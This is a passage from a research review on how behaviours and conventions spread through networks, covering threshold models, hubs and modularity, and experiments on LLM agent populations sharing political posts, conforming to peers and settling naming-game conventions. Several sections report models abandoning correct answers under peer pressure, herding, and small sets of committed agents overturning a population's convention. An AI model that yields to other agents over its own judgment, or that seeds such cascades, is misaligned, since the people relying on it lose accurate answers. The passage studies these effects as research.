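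A behaviour that required two contacts still needed wide bridges to spread when the network had hubs. On a clustered scale-free network, it almost always failed to spread once more than 0.1% of the links had been redirected. Most nodes had fewer than five links, so neighbourhoods outside the hubs' reach had few to spare for connecting to each other.

In *Cascade Dynamics of Multiplex Propagation*, Centola, Macy and Eguíluz compared how well different networks spread a behaviour that starts with one agent and all its contacts. An agent's threshold is the fraction of its contacts that must adopt the behaviour before it does. On a ring, the highest threshold at which the behaviour can spread is 1/2, however many links each agent has. On a large random network it is $1/\langle k\rangle$, or one contact, where $\langle k\rangle$ is the average number of contacts. They also tested a real network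 from the Internet Movie Database, with an average of about 25 links per node. Its highest threshold was about 0.1, which fell to 0.04 when they redirected the links at random without changing the number at each node. Of these two versions, only the original could therefore spread behaviours that required more than one contact.

### Why hubs can resist

A hub is much easier to convert when adoption requires a fixed number of its contacts to have adopted than when it requires a fraction of them. A hub with 200 contacts converts easily if two adopters are enough, but if it needs 18% of its contacts, 36 must adopt first. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) studies the fractional rule, under which an agent adopts once at least a fraction $\varphi$ of its contacts have adopted, and never goes back.

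A single seed in a large, sparse random network gives almost every agent near it only one adopting contact. The behaviour can therefore spread at first only through *vulnerable* agents, for which one contact is enough. These are the agents with $k\le 1/\varphi$ links. At $\varphi=0.18$, this means five or fewer. If $v_k$ is the share of agents with $k$ links that are vulnerable, a large cascade is possible when

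$$\sum_k k(k-1)\,v_k\,P(k)>\langle k\rangle .$$

The factor $k$ is there because a random link is more likely to lead to an agent with many links. The factor $k-1$ counts the links through which that agent can pass the behaviour on. If $v_k$ equalled $\lambda$ for every degree, this would be the threshold for a simple contagion with immunity. Here, however, $v_k$ falls as the degree rises, so a hub adds nothing to this sum, even though its large $k(k-1)$ would add a great deal to the sum for a simple contagion.

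In the network of 990 ordinary agents and 10 hubs, with $\varphi=0.18$, only the ordinary agents are vulnerable. The two sides of the condition are 11.9 and 5.96, so each early adopter converts about two others on average (or 1.6 if two hubs can share at most one link). In a random network without hubs, where everyone has 4 links, each would convert about three. The hubs slow the early spread because many links lead to them and one adopting contact isn't enough to convert them. In a network where every agent has 6 links, one contact is only 17% of an agent's contacts, which is below $\varphi$, so no agent is vulnerable and a single seed can't start a large cascade.

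Adding links can therefore make spread more or less likely. In an ordinary random graph with $\varphi=0.18$, the condition holds for average degrees between about 1 and 5.8. Below this range, the network is too fragmented for anything to spread far, and above it, most agents have too many contacts for one adopter to sway them. Near the upper limit, cascades are rare but very large. At an average degree of 6.14, a little above the limit for an infinite network, Watts found one such cascade in 1,000 trials with 1,000 nodes. A test that starts from a single randomly chosen adopter would almost always miss the risk of a large cascade in such a network.

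Hubs are hard to convert, but they can be effective seeds. A cascade starts if at least one of the seed's contacts belongs to the large connected cluster of vulnerable agents. If this cluster contains 1% of all agents, a seed with 200 contacts has an 87% chance of starting a cascade, compared with 4% for a seed with 4 contacts. Watts found that a random seed is less likely to start a cascade in a network with very unequal degrees than in an ordinary random graph with the same average degree.

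Unequal thresholds have the opposite effect and make large cascades more likely. An agent that is vulnerable because of a low threshold may also have many links, while one that is vulnerable because it has few contacts can't pass much on. *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (2026) finds that the effect of thresholds depends on how vulnerability is distributed among nodes with different numbers of links. The role of hubs among AI agents thus depends on whether the agents respond to the number or the fraction of their contacts that have adopted something. Baumann and Starnini measured a response that follows neither rule exactly.

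### Separate groups

A simple contagion needs only one link to enter a new group, although this may take a long time. Complex contagion involves a trade-off between links inside a group, which provide the reinforcement that gets a behaviour started, and links between groups, which are needed to spread it further.

In two large hypothetical teams, every agent has 20 contacts and adopts a behaviour once 5 of them have. At the start, 40% of the first team and none of the second have adopted it. For simplicity, we assume that the share of adopters among any agent's contacts in a team equals the share in that whole team.

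| Contacts in the other team | Modularity | Adopting contacts at first, first team | Adopting contacts later, second team | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 0.4 | 7.2 | 2 | Only the first team adopts |
| 6 of 20 | 0.2 | 5.6 | 6 | Both teams adopt |
| 10 of 20 | 0 | 4.0 | – | No further adoption |

With 2 contacts in the other team, the behaviour spreads throughout the first team but not beyond it. With 10, the seeds' influence is split between both teams and is too weak to spread the behaviour in either. Everyone adopts the behaviour only with 5 to 7 contacts in the other team. Nematzadeh, Ferrara and colleagues analysed this trade-off in *Optimal network modularity for information diffusion* (2014).

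The best degree of separation depends on how many seeds there are and where they are placed. If seeds made up 60% of the first team, the behaviour would reach everyone even with no separation between the teams, because each agent would start with 6 adopting contacts. If the original seeds were scattered evenly over both teams, every agent would start with 4 adopting contacts, however many links joined the teams. Modularity helps here only because the seeds are all in one team.

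### Contagion inside groups

Ordinary links join two agents at a time, but three agents in one conversation may influence each other in ways that three separate pairs do not. An agent might ignore each of two colleagues in private and give way when they agree in front of it. According to Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, Iacopini and colleagues proved in 2019 that such group effects can make adoption jump suddenly instead of rising gradually. In a well-mixed population with a recovery rate of 1, the share of adopters $\rho$ changes as

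$$\frac{d\rho}{dt}=-\rho+(1-\rho)\left(\beta_1\rho+\beta_2\rho^2\right),$$

where $\beta_1$ is the strength of influence from single contacts and $\beta_2$ that of influence from two adopters together. The second term contains $\rho^2$ because both of the others have to be adopters.

With $\beta_1=0.5$ and no group influence, the behaviour always dies out. With $\beta_2=4$, the right-hand side is also zero at $\rho=0.18$ and $\rho=0.70$. If fewer than 18% of agents have the behaviour at the start, it still dies out, and if more than 18% have it, it grows to 70%. An experimenter who sees the behaviour die out from a small seed therefore can't tell whether it would spread from a larger one.

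Lu and colleagues found a similar jump in 1,040 simulations with rule-based agents, some interacting in pairs and others in groups that followed a majority rule. In groups of three, a behaviour that started with 5% of agents ended at 1.6%, and one that started with 15% ended at 96.6%. The tipping point was about 10% for groups of three and 15% for groups of five. When the behaviour started with 10% of agents, every run with groups of three ended near 1% or near 96%.

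They argue that Moltbook lacks this kind of group influence. A typical thread there has one author and many commenters who do not answer each other, so it looks like a group but works like a star. They conclude that the forum's structure prevents collective behaviour from emerging. Their own simulations fit this conclusion poorly. When 5% of agents started with the behaviour, it spread to about 91% of the population in pairs but failed to spread in groups. A lone adopter is outvoted in a group of three but has a chance in a pair. If Moltbook's threads work as pairs, a small number of seeds might spread something more easily than they would in real groups.

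### Do long links help after all?

Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, challenged the conclusion that long links hold complex contagion back. The ring example assumes that an agent with only one adopting contact never adopts. They cite studies of real adoption in which many people adopted after a single contact, and in which each contact beyond the first raised the adoption rate less than fivefold, whereas under a strict threshold the rate would jump from zero.

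They therefore gave every agent with only one adopting contact a small probability $q$ of adopting in each round. On the ring with 4 links per agent, a behaviour that requires two contacts takes $n/2$ rounds to reach $n$ agents. They then kept each agent's links to its immediate neighbours and replaced the other half of the links with random ones. Under the strict rule, the behaviour would now stop spreading almost at once. With occasional adoption after one contact, the behaviour reached every agent in about $\sqrt{n}/q$ rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For large $n$, this is faster than the original ring as long as $q$ is well above $1/\sqrt{n}$. In simulations with 1,000 agents, a $q$ of 0.0074 was enough.

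At first, the behaviour spreads slowly along the ring through these rare adoptions. Each new adopter adds about two random links. In a network of 10,000 agents, 70 adopters have about 140 random links, which form nearly 10,000 pairs. Each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to the same agent, so at least one pair is likely to do so. That agent then has two adopting contacts and adopts, which starts the behaviour spreading in a distant part of the ring. Random links can therefore help a lot once there are 70 adopters, even though they don't help the first 2. But if a network of $n$ agents has far fewer than $\sqrt{n}$ random links, such pairs are too rare and the links only slow the spread.

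Eckles and colleagues also ran simulations on hundreds of real social networks, from villages in China, India and Uganda to Facebook friendships at American colleges. An agent with two adopting contacts always adopted, and one with a single adopting contact had a 5% chance of adopting per round. Redirecting 10% of the links at random reduced the average time for adoption to reach 90% of the network in every set of networks. Adding random links also sped up adoption more than adding links between agents with common contacts. The direction of the effect stayed the same when they lowered the 5% chance to 0.1%, and when they set the threshold for certain adoption at half of an agent's contacts.

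Centola and Macy had also tried random variation in adoption, but they found that long links still slowed the spread and eventually stopped it. They attribute this to adopters also being able to drop the behaviour by chance, which isolated adopters were the most likely to do. In the main model of Eckles and colleagues, adoption is permanent, so every rare success contributes to the spread.

Repeated chances to adopt also matter. With $q=0.01$, an agent with a single adopting contact has a 63% probability of adopting within 100 rounds if it gets a new chance every round, but only a 1% probability if it decides once. In Baumann and Starnini's experiment, for example, an agent that declined to share a post decided again only when another contact shared it. Long links are therefore most likely to help a complex contagion if agents keep what they adopt and encounter the same adopter repeatedly.

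The table assumes that each feature varies while the others stay the same.

| Feature | Simple contagion | Needs a number of contacts | Needs a fraction of contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| More links per agent | Help if agents broadcast; with a fixed sending budget, the mean-field threshold stays the same | Help | Help while links are scarce, then hinder |
| Hubs | Help greatly if they broadcast; with a fixed budget, the mean-field threshold stays the same | Easy to convert, but spread beyond them still needs wide bridges | Hinder spread from random seeds, but make strong seeds themselves |
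| Clustering | Slows spread | Helps by providing reinforcement | Helps by providing reinforcement |
| Long links in place of local ones | Speed up spread | Too many stop it under a strict rule; they speed it up if one contact is sometimes enough and adoption lasts | As for a number of contacts |
| Separate groups | Slow spread from group to group | Help it start if the seeds are together, but hinder it from leaving the group | As for a number of contacts |

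## How do AI agents react to what their contacts do, and what cascades follow?

Researchers who model contagion among people usually have to assume that adoption depends on either the number or the fraction of a person's contacts who have already adopted. With AI agents, they can instead give a language model the same situation thousands of times and count its answers. Baumann and Starnini did this for agents deciding whether to share a political post.

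### A thousand agents and four posts

The agents ran on mistral:7b, a small open model. The prompt told each agent to act as a social media user trying to maximise engagement. It then gave the text of a post, stated that $m$ of the $k$ peers the agent follows supported it, and asked whether the agent would reshare it, yes or no. The four posts were "Migration must be limited", "Migration must be stopped", "The police should be defunded" and "Everybody should have the right to own a gun".

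Baumann and Starnini used three kinds of network, each with 1,000 agents. Two were random graphs, in which agents had an average of 2 and 5 contacts. The third grew by Barabási and Albert's rule, with each new agent forming three links, which gives an average of nearly 6 contacts and hubs with up to 155. In a random graph with an average of 2 contacts, about 14% of agents have none, and the largest connected part contains only about 80% of the agents, so no cascade can reach everyone.

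Each cascade started with randomly chosen agents, called seeds, that had already shared the post. In each round, an agent decided whether to share the post if more of its contacts had shared it since its last decision. Agents that declined decided again when another contact shared, but had no memory of having declined. Agents could not undo a share. For each network and post, the simulation ran 100 cascades at each of up to 12 seed fractions, ranging from 2% to 26% of agents.

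### Neither a fixed fraction nor a fixed number

The *response function* $f(m,k)$ gives the chance that an agent with $k$ contacts answers yes to a single query if $m$ of those contacts have already shared the post. Baumann and Starnini estimated it from 200 queries for each combination of $m$ and $k$, covering 147 values of $k$ up to 155, for a total of about two million queries per post.

Whether an agent shared a post depended on both the number and the fraction of its contacts who had shared it. Agents with 2 sharers among 10 contacts shared at most 1% of the time, while agents with 20 among 100 shared between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. When only one contact had shared the post about the police, the probability that an agent shared it was 69% if it had two contacts and 23% if it had three.

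The table shows how the response changes with degree by giving the point at which an agent has a 50% chance of sharing. Its ranges cover the four posts, and its last column is the fraction multiplied by the degree.

| Contacts | Fraction that must have shared | Number that must have shared |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | 12–18 |

An agent with more contacts needs more of them to share before it converts, but a smaller fraction. A hub with 152 contacts needs 12 to 18 sharers. It would need only 6 or 7 if the required number were the same for every agent. In Watts's model, where the required fraction is the same for every agent, it would need about 46, based on the 30% typical of agents with 20 contacts.

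### From one decision to a whole cascade

An agent with three sharing contacts has had up to three chances to share, one for each time the number rose. It has not shared only if it declined every time. Since it does not remember earlier decisions, the probabilities of declining multiply, and the probability that it has shared by the time $m$ contacts have done so is

$$F(m,k)=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}\bigl[1-f(j,k)\bigr].$$

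If $f$ is 0.1 with one sharer, 0.2 with two and 0.3 with three, then $F=1-0.9\times0.8\times0.7$, or about 50%, although the chance of sharing was never more than 30% at any single decision. Repeated chances especially increase the likelihood that hubs share. Once a fifth of its contacts have shared, an agent with 10 contacts has had two chances and one with 100 has had twenty.

$F$ is enough to predict the cascade without running any more agents. Let $\rho_0$ be the seed fraction and $\Theta$ the probability that a random link leads to an agent that has shared. The agent at the end of the link is either a seed or has been persuaded by some of its other $k-1$ contacts, so

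$$\Theta=\rho_0+(1-\rho_0)\sum_k\frac{kP(k)}{\langle k\rangle}\sum_{m=0}^{k-1}\binom{k-1}{m}\Theta^m(1-\Theta)^{k-1-m}F(m,k).$$

Starting from $\Theta=0$ and repeatedly inserting the result into the right-hand side of the equation gives the smallest solution, which is where the cascade stops. If a slightly larger $\rho_0$ makes that solution disappear, $\Theta$ jumps to a much higher solution, and the cascade goes from small to nearly complete. The equation assumes that an agent's contacts are rarely linked to each other. This is true of all three networks, but it would not be true of a clustered network.

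The predictions agreed closely with the full simulations. This confirms the theory but is only weak evidence that agents in general are predictable, because these agents see only the post, $m$ and $k$, and the measurement covered all three. Even so, the police post spread at slightly smaller seeds than predicted from its measured response, and it is unclear why.

### Where cascades tip

Baumann and Starnini define the *tipping seed* as the smallest seed fraction that makes a cascade reach half of the agents. The table gives the tipping seeds predicted from the measured responses.

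| Post | Random graph, average degree 2 | Random graph, average degree 5 | Barabási–Albert network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration must be limited | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Migration must be stopped | Above 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| The police should be defunded | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Right to own a gun | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

All four posts tip with fewer seed agents on the Barabási–Albert network, which has hubs, than on the random graph of similar density. If 10% of agents are seeds, a hub with 152 contacts sees about 15 of them. That is around the number it needs to share the post, and it has had about 15 chances to say yes. An agent with three contacts has only a 27% chance of seeing any seed. The hubs are therefore likely to share early and expose many others. The Barabási–Albert network also has slightly more links and no agent with fewer than three contacts, which may explain some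 of the difference.

The choice of post affects the tipping seed about as much as the choice of network does. Replacing "limited" with "stopped" doubles the tipping seed on the denser random graph. In the full simulations, tipping seeds differed between posts by a factor of 3.5 on that graph and 2.6 on the Barabási–Albert network.

### Why a response from one large group fails

Earlier studies measured a single response in a well-mixed population and applied it to every agent. In a well-mixed group of 156 agents, each agent sees the other 155, so the measurement gives only $f(m,155)$. Baumann and Starnini tested what happens when this response is applied to every agent on their networks.

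Predicting network cascades from behavior in the large group fails in opposite directions, depending on whether one matches the fraction of contacts who have shared or the number. If one of an agent's three contacts has shared, the fraction is 33%. A member of the large group would almost certainly share at that fraction, so matching by fraction predicts that the post takes over every network from a seed of 0.5%. Matching by number predicts that the post hardly spreads beyond the seeds on any network, because the agent has only one contact who has shared, and a member of the large group needs a dozen or so sharers. The real cascades lie between these extremes.

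The predictions also fail on networks without hubs. On regular networks with 6 to 12 contacts per agent, the predicted cascade size was off by between 16% and 66% of the population, averaged over seed fractions from 0.5% to 30%.

An experimenter could instead measure the response at many degrees and average the curves. This is exact on a regular network, where every agent has the same degree, but the error grows as degrees become more unequal. Baumann and Starnini started with a regular network of 7 links per agent and gradually moved links towards well-connected agents, keeping the average degree at 7. The error rose from zero to between 17% and 30% of the population. On the Barabási–Albert network, it was between 17% and 38%.

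The average is wrong there because it gives every degree equal weight, however many agents have it. Agents with ten or more contacts are 11% of the population but account for 94% of the curves. The resulting average agent is close to a hub. For the post about limiting migration, it needs only 20% of its contacts to have shared, while the agents with three to five contacts, who make up most of the network, need 37% to 46%. The average therefore predicts a cascade that starts far too easily, from a seed of 1% or less.

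An experimenter who sampled agents at random would not make this mistake. When both averages are calculated from the theory, weighting each degree by its share of all link ends gives an error of 4% to 15% on the Barabási–Albert network, compared with 15% to 36% for the plain average. Much of the headline error therefore comes from using the plain average. But neither of the two weighted averages that Baumann and Starnini tried eliminated the error, and both increased it in three of the twelve combinations of post and network.

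Nor can one correct the average with a factor calculated from the network. To a first approximation, the error is a weighted sum,

$$\Delta\rho=\sum_{m,k}W(m,k)\,\delta F(m,k),$$

where $\delta F$ is the difference between the true and the averaged response, and $W$ is large for the combinations of $m$ and $k$ that agents actually encounter during the cascade. $W$ also gives extra weight to hubs and grows steeply near the tipping point. Two posts whose responses depend equally strongly on degree can therefore produce different errors if they do so at different places. On the denser random graph, three of the posts had almost the same overall dependence on degree, but their errors were 4%, 7% and 11%.

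Measuring the response at every degree takes many queries, because an agent with $k$ contacts can see $k$ different numbers of sharers. Covering all degrees up to 1,000 in the same way would take about 100 million queries per post. For larger hubs, one would have to extrapolate, and nobody knows how regular the response is.

### The gun-rights exception

Only the post about guns tipped more easily on the sparsest network than on the denser ones. Agents with few contacts reacted to it very differently than they did to the other posts.

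| Post | One of two contacts has shared | One of three contacts has shared |
|---|---|---|
| Migration must be limited | 41% | 20% |
| Migration must be stopped | 4% | 2% |
| The police should be defunded | 69% | 23% |
| Right to own a gun | 100% | 82% |

For an agent with two or three contacts, the gun post is close to a simple contagion, in which one sharing contact is enough to make an agent share. On the sparse network, where most agents have few contacts, each new sharer triggers on average 0.79 further shares through agents who need only one sharing contact. By Watts's condition, a value above 1 would let a single seed start a large cascade. At 0.79, a large cascade needs a few more seeds, and seeding 1.6% of the population leads to about 73% sharing, which is most of the agents the cascade could reach. For the other posts, the value is between 0.03 and 0.33, and the cascade always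 grows gradually with the seed fraction.

The averaged response gives an agent with one sharer among three contacts a 45% chance of sharing the gun post. The true figure is 82%, so the average wrongly predicts no large cascade on the sparse network. In every other case, averaging overestimated how easily posts spread. An auditor who relied on it would usually raise false alarms, but would have missed this cascade.

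At 20 contacts, the four posts need similar fractions, so a test on only well-connected agents would not have revealed that the gun post differed from the others. It is unclear why it differed. The model may lean towards the opinion or react to the wording, and Baumann and Starnini did not test paraphrases.

### People on Skype and Twitter

Human data come closer to a fixed fraction. Karsai, Iñiguez and colleagues (2016), in *Local cascades induced global contagion*, followed purchases of Skype call credit for 89 months on a network of 510 million registered users. For each buyer, they counted the contacts who had bought credit earlier. The distribution of these counts varied with the number of contacts, but when they divided each count by the buyer's number of contacts, all the distributions fell on the same curve, with an average of 0.19.

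The fraction of a user's contacts who had already bought credit may not be the fraction that persuaded the user to buy. If everyone bought at a random time regardless of their friends, the typical fraction would also be about the same for users with few and many contacts. Karsai and colleagues report evidence of social influence from a comparison with a null model, but they could not vary a user's contacts and observe the effect, as one can with an agent.

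*How Visibility and Divided Attention Constrain Social Contagion* (Hodas and Lerman, 2012) measured how often Twitter users passed on a web link that had appeared in their feed exactly once. Its fitted curve gives 3.4% for a user who follows 10 accounts and 0.6% for one who follows 100. Hodas and Lerman attribute the difference to limited attention, because the feed of a person who follows many accounts moves quickly and most posts in it go unread. When they divided the number of exposures by the number of accounts followed, users who followed few accounts and users who followed many responded almost alike.

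The agents in Baumann and Starnini's experiment cannot overlook a post, because it is always in their prompt. This could explain why hubs in the experiment are easier to convert than people with many contacts. A deployed agent that reads only the top of its feed would miss posts, as people do, and a hub among such agents might be as hard to reach as a busy Twitter user.

### Stronger models

No one seems to have repeated the full measurement with a stronger model, but several experiments test parts of it. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, to choose the missing word in a sentence. They then told each model that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all chosen a word that it picked less often on its own.

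The participants were always unanimous, so the fraction was always 100%, and a rule based only on the fraction would predict the same effect for one participant as for ten. When the suggested word was one the model sometimes produced by itself, one participant raised the rate at which the model chose it by 22 percentage points, and ten raised it by 49. Nearly all of the increase came by the fifth participant. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, found a similar pattern with 23 models. One peer with a wrong answer overturned 11.2% of correct answers on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and four unanimous peers overturned 22.8%.

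Fractions alone therefore do not explain how stronger models respond either. But unanimous peers are a special case, and these results do not show whether a frontier model would respond differently to 20 sharers among 100 contacts than to 2 among 10.

Content also matters for these models. In Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's experiment, even ten participants had practically no effect when they chose a word far in meaning from the model's own. The models also varied widely, so a response function measured on one model is a poor guide to a population that runs on another. With ten participants and a word the model sometimes used, the shift was 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Among older models, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that GPT-4o-mini changed its answer when only a minority of its peers disagreed, whereas Gemini 1.5 Flash generally changed its answer only when over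 70% did.

More capable models may be less swayed by other agents' choices when they can judge the options themselves. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), agents on 13 models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some populations, each agent saw how many recommendations every song had so far from the whole population, so there was no network. The more capable the model, the less these totals shifted recommendations away from what agents chose independently.

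This seems to contradict De Marzo and colleagues' finding that more capable models followed the majority more closely. But their agents chose between two meaningless labels and could base their choice only on the majority's, while an agent judging lyrics can form its own opinion.

The AI agents resisted the crowd, but their populations were still not good at recovering from a bad start. Hashemi and colleagues checked whether popularity moved closer to the independent choices between the first and second halves of each run. It did in 15 of 16 runs of the human experiment they took as their model, but among AI agents it moved in no consistent direction. The comparison is loose because the people listened to songs by real bands and could sample as many as they liked.

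### Agents that talk and change their minds

Contacts usually give reasons as well as stating their views. In *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026), groups of 32 agents running on four smaller models exchanged written messages about mathematics problems or political statements for eight rounds. On the mathematics problems, agents with the right answer had more influence than agents with the wrong one. Two agents with the same $m$ and $k$ may therefore react differently because of what their contacts wrote, and a response function of $m$ and $k$ alone cannot represent that difference. Even so, a fairly simple formula that El and colleagues fitted to groups on random networks also predicted opinions on other kinds of network. Prediction may thus remain possible when agents exchange reasons, if the formula includes who holds which view.

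Agents may also drop what they have adopted, which Baumann and Starnini ruled out. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured both adopting and dropping with two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B. Each agent heard that some of its ten peers accepted a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston. The probability that the agent accepted it too followed an S-shaped curve as the number of accepting peers changed. To accept a plausible forecast, agents needed three accepting peers if these were described as experts, but more than nine if they were described as unreliable.

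Banerjee and Moghaddas then placed 30 agents on a network and added others that would never give up the belief. They kept adding these agents until everyone accepted it, then removed them, and acceptance stayed at 100%. For agents like these, treating adoption as permanent is a reasonable approximation once a belief has taken over, but it may not be while few agents hold it.

They also found that beliefs spread further on clustered networks, reaching 67% of agents compared with 43% on random networks of the same degree, as expected of a complex contagion. But their simulation expressed the number of each agent's contacts who shared the belief as a figure out of ten, so they assumed that only the fraction of contacts matters. The result could change for agents with very different degrees.

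Evidence from deployed agents is much weaker. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, traced phrases of two to five words through three weeks of posts on Moltbook and counted an agent as adopting a phrase if others had used it before. They conclude that each further exposure adds less than the one before. However, their coefficients imply a probability of adoption of 0.8% with no exposure, 3% after five exposures and 9% after ten, so at first each exposure adds more. The returns diminish from the start only on the logarithmic scale of the regression. In a second analysis, each further exposure was associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption. With phrases as short as two words, many of these adoptions are probably coincidences, and the data do not record which posts an agent had read.

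## Does the network change which convention agents settle on and how easily it is overturned?

A convention is easier to reverse than the decision to share a post in Baumann and Starnini's experiment, which an agent could not undo. When agents need to use the same name for a thing or the same format for a file, several options may be equally good, and each agent can switch whenever the others do. A network could affect which option a population settles on and how many agents it takes to replace that option later. Researchers study both questions with the naming game.

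### How the naming game works

In the version for language models, each interaction has four steps.

1. The experimenter draws two agents at random, or two linked agents if there is a network.
2. Each agent receives a prompt with the rules, the allowed words and a record of its last few interactions.
3. Both agents choose a word at the same time.
4. If the words match, both gain 100 points. Otherwise, both lose 50. Each agent adds the two words and the result to its record, which drops its oldest entry once it is full.

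The prompt does not mention a population, so agents only try to match their next partner. Time is measured in *population rounds*, each with as many interactions as there are agents.

In the classical game, which has no language model, a speaker picks a word from its own list. If the hearer's list also has the word, both agents delete all their other words. Otherwise, the hearer adds it. *Non-equilibrium dynamics of language games on complex networks* (2006) reports that agents on simple lattices take longer to agree than agents in well-mixed populations but need less memory. In a well-mixed population, the memory each agent needs grows as the square root of the number of agents.

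### Bias and critical mass in well-mixed populations

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tested groups of 24 agents that chose among ten letters, with a record of five interactions. The four models used, from Llama 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Groups on all four models agreed on a letter, within 15 population rounds for three of the models.

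Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference at first. With an empty record, an agent on Llama 3.1 chose M over Q 50.8% of the time, no different from chance. After it had said M and heard Q, then said Q and heard M, it chose M 85% of the time. When the letters in that record were swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Because of such asymmetries, agents chose M 56% of the time in their third interaction. Their partners then heard M more often, which increased its lead. Ashery and colleagues call the likelier winner of a pair the *strong* convention and the other the *weak* one.

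They then started groups in full agreement on one letter and added committed agents that always said the other. The critical mass, the share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention, ranged from 2% (1 agent of 48) to 67% (16 of 24). It depended on the model and on which letter the group already used, since a strong convention took more agents to overturn. On Llama 3.1, groups abandoned the weak convention without any committed agents.

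Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may just be reproducing what their training data contain about such games. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) cites as evidence against this the tipping points and the biases that appear in groups but not in single agents. The dispute matters less for the effects of networks, because if the same model plays the same game on two networks and the results differ, its training data cannot explain the difference.

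### Why large populations are more predictable

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025; published in *PNAS* in 2026), Flint, Aiello and colleagues simulated populations too large to study by querying the model directly. With two words and a record of up to five interactions, an agent can have only 1,365 different records, so they showed each one to the model once and tabulated the probability it gave each word. A simulated agent looks up its current record in this table, or *policy*, and draws a word with those probabilities. In smaller groups, the results closely matched those from real queries.

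The strong word won more often in larger populations. When agents on GPT-4o chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 63% of runs in the smallest populations, then 72%, 98% and 100% as population size increased. A few early coincidences can decide the winner in a small group, but they cancel out in a large one. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

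Large populations on Llama 3.1 never agreed when the words were "young" and "old", or "more" and "less". Flint and colleagues explain this with a mean-field equation. If $x_k$ is the share of agents with record $k$, then

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt}=-x_k+\sum_{i,j}x_ix_jP_k(i,j),$$

where $P_k(i,j)$ is the probability that an agent with record $i$ has record $k$ after meeting an agent with record $j$. Full agreement on either word is a steady state of this equation, but it lasts only if small departures from it shrink. For "more" and "less", departures from both kinds of agreement grow, so the population remains a mixture.

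### Sixteen agents on eight networks

In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) put 16 agents on eight of Mason and Watts's original networks, in which every agent has three links. The agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose among ten letters and remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 interactions. Four of the networks have short routes between agents and little clustering. The other four have longer routes, and some of these have tight clusters connected by only a few agents. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call the second group centralised, although none of the networks has a hub.

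Networks with longer routes kept more letters in use than networks with short routes at every memory length, and longer memories increased that number on both kinds of network. When memory rose from 2 to 10 interactions, the time until the number of letters stopped falling rose from 26 to 38 population rounds on the networks with short routes, but fell from 58 to 12 on those with longer routes. Settling quickly did not mean agreeing, because clusters with long memories soon fixed on different letters and kept them.

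Most interactions still succeeded. On the networks with longer routes, agents that remembered ten interactions matched their partners 89% of the time at the end, because most of their partners belonged to the same cluster. The success rate alone therefore would not show that the population had split. Brokers did worse than other agents in all eight networks, presumably because their contacts on different sides used different letters.

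Mehdizadeh and Hilbert did not test hubs or committed agents. Passaro and colleagues tested both, in much larger populations.

### Speed on four large networks

Passaro and colleagues took the policies of Flint and colleagues' four models (GPT-4o, Phi-4, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B) and simulated between 1,000 and 100,000 agents on four networks:

- a complete graph (the well-mixed population)
- a *hub network* with a heavy-tailed degree distribution and an average of 8.64 links per agent among 10,000 agents
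- a *near-regular network*, in which 84% of agents have four or five links and the average is 4.76
- a random regular network, in which every agent has four links

Agents remembered five interactions and chose between two words. The eleven word pairs, such as "she" and "he", came from a benchmark for social stereotypes. Most combinations of model, word pair, network and population size had 1,000 runs.

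For three of the models, the complete graph was fastest, followed by the hub network, the near-regular network and the regular network. Their average degrees follow the same order, so the hub network may be faster than the last two because it has more links, rather than because it has hubs. Adding links alone made the regular network much faster. With four links per agent, QwQ-32B populations took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long as on the complete graph, depending on the words. With 16 links, they took at most 1.8 times as long, and with 256, at most 1.05 times. Llama 3.1 did not follow the pattern, and for three of its word pairs the order was reversed.

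Hubs gained only a small head start from their many interactions. On the hub network, agents with four or five links typically took 1.5 times as many rounds as agents with 36 or more to reach the same success rate, but the hubs had taken part in about eight times as many interactions by the time they reached it. An agent's success therefore depended mostly on how close the whole population was to agreement, which makes sense because experience helps little in this game while partners still disagree.

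### When a different word wins

Leaving aside Llama 3.1's two problem pairs, agents reached agreement in every run on every network for all 42 remaining combinations of model and word pair. In 40 of the 42, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions came from GPT-4o.

When the options were "she" and "he", "she" won 95% of runs on the complete graph with 1,000 agents and every run with larger populations. On the regular network, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and all of them with 100,000. When the options were "tall" and "short", "tall" won at least 99.5% of runs on the complete graph. "Short" won at least 94.5% on the regular network and between 54% and 88% on the near-regular one.

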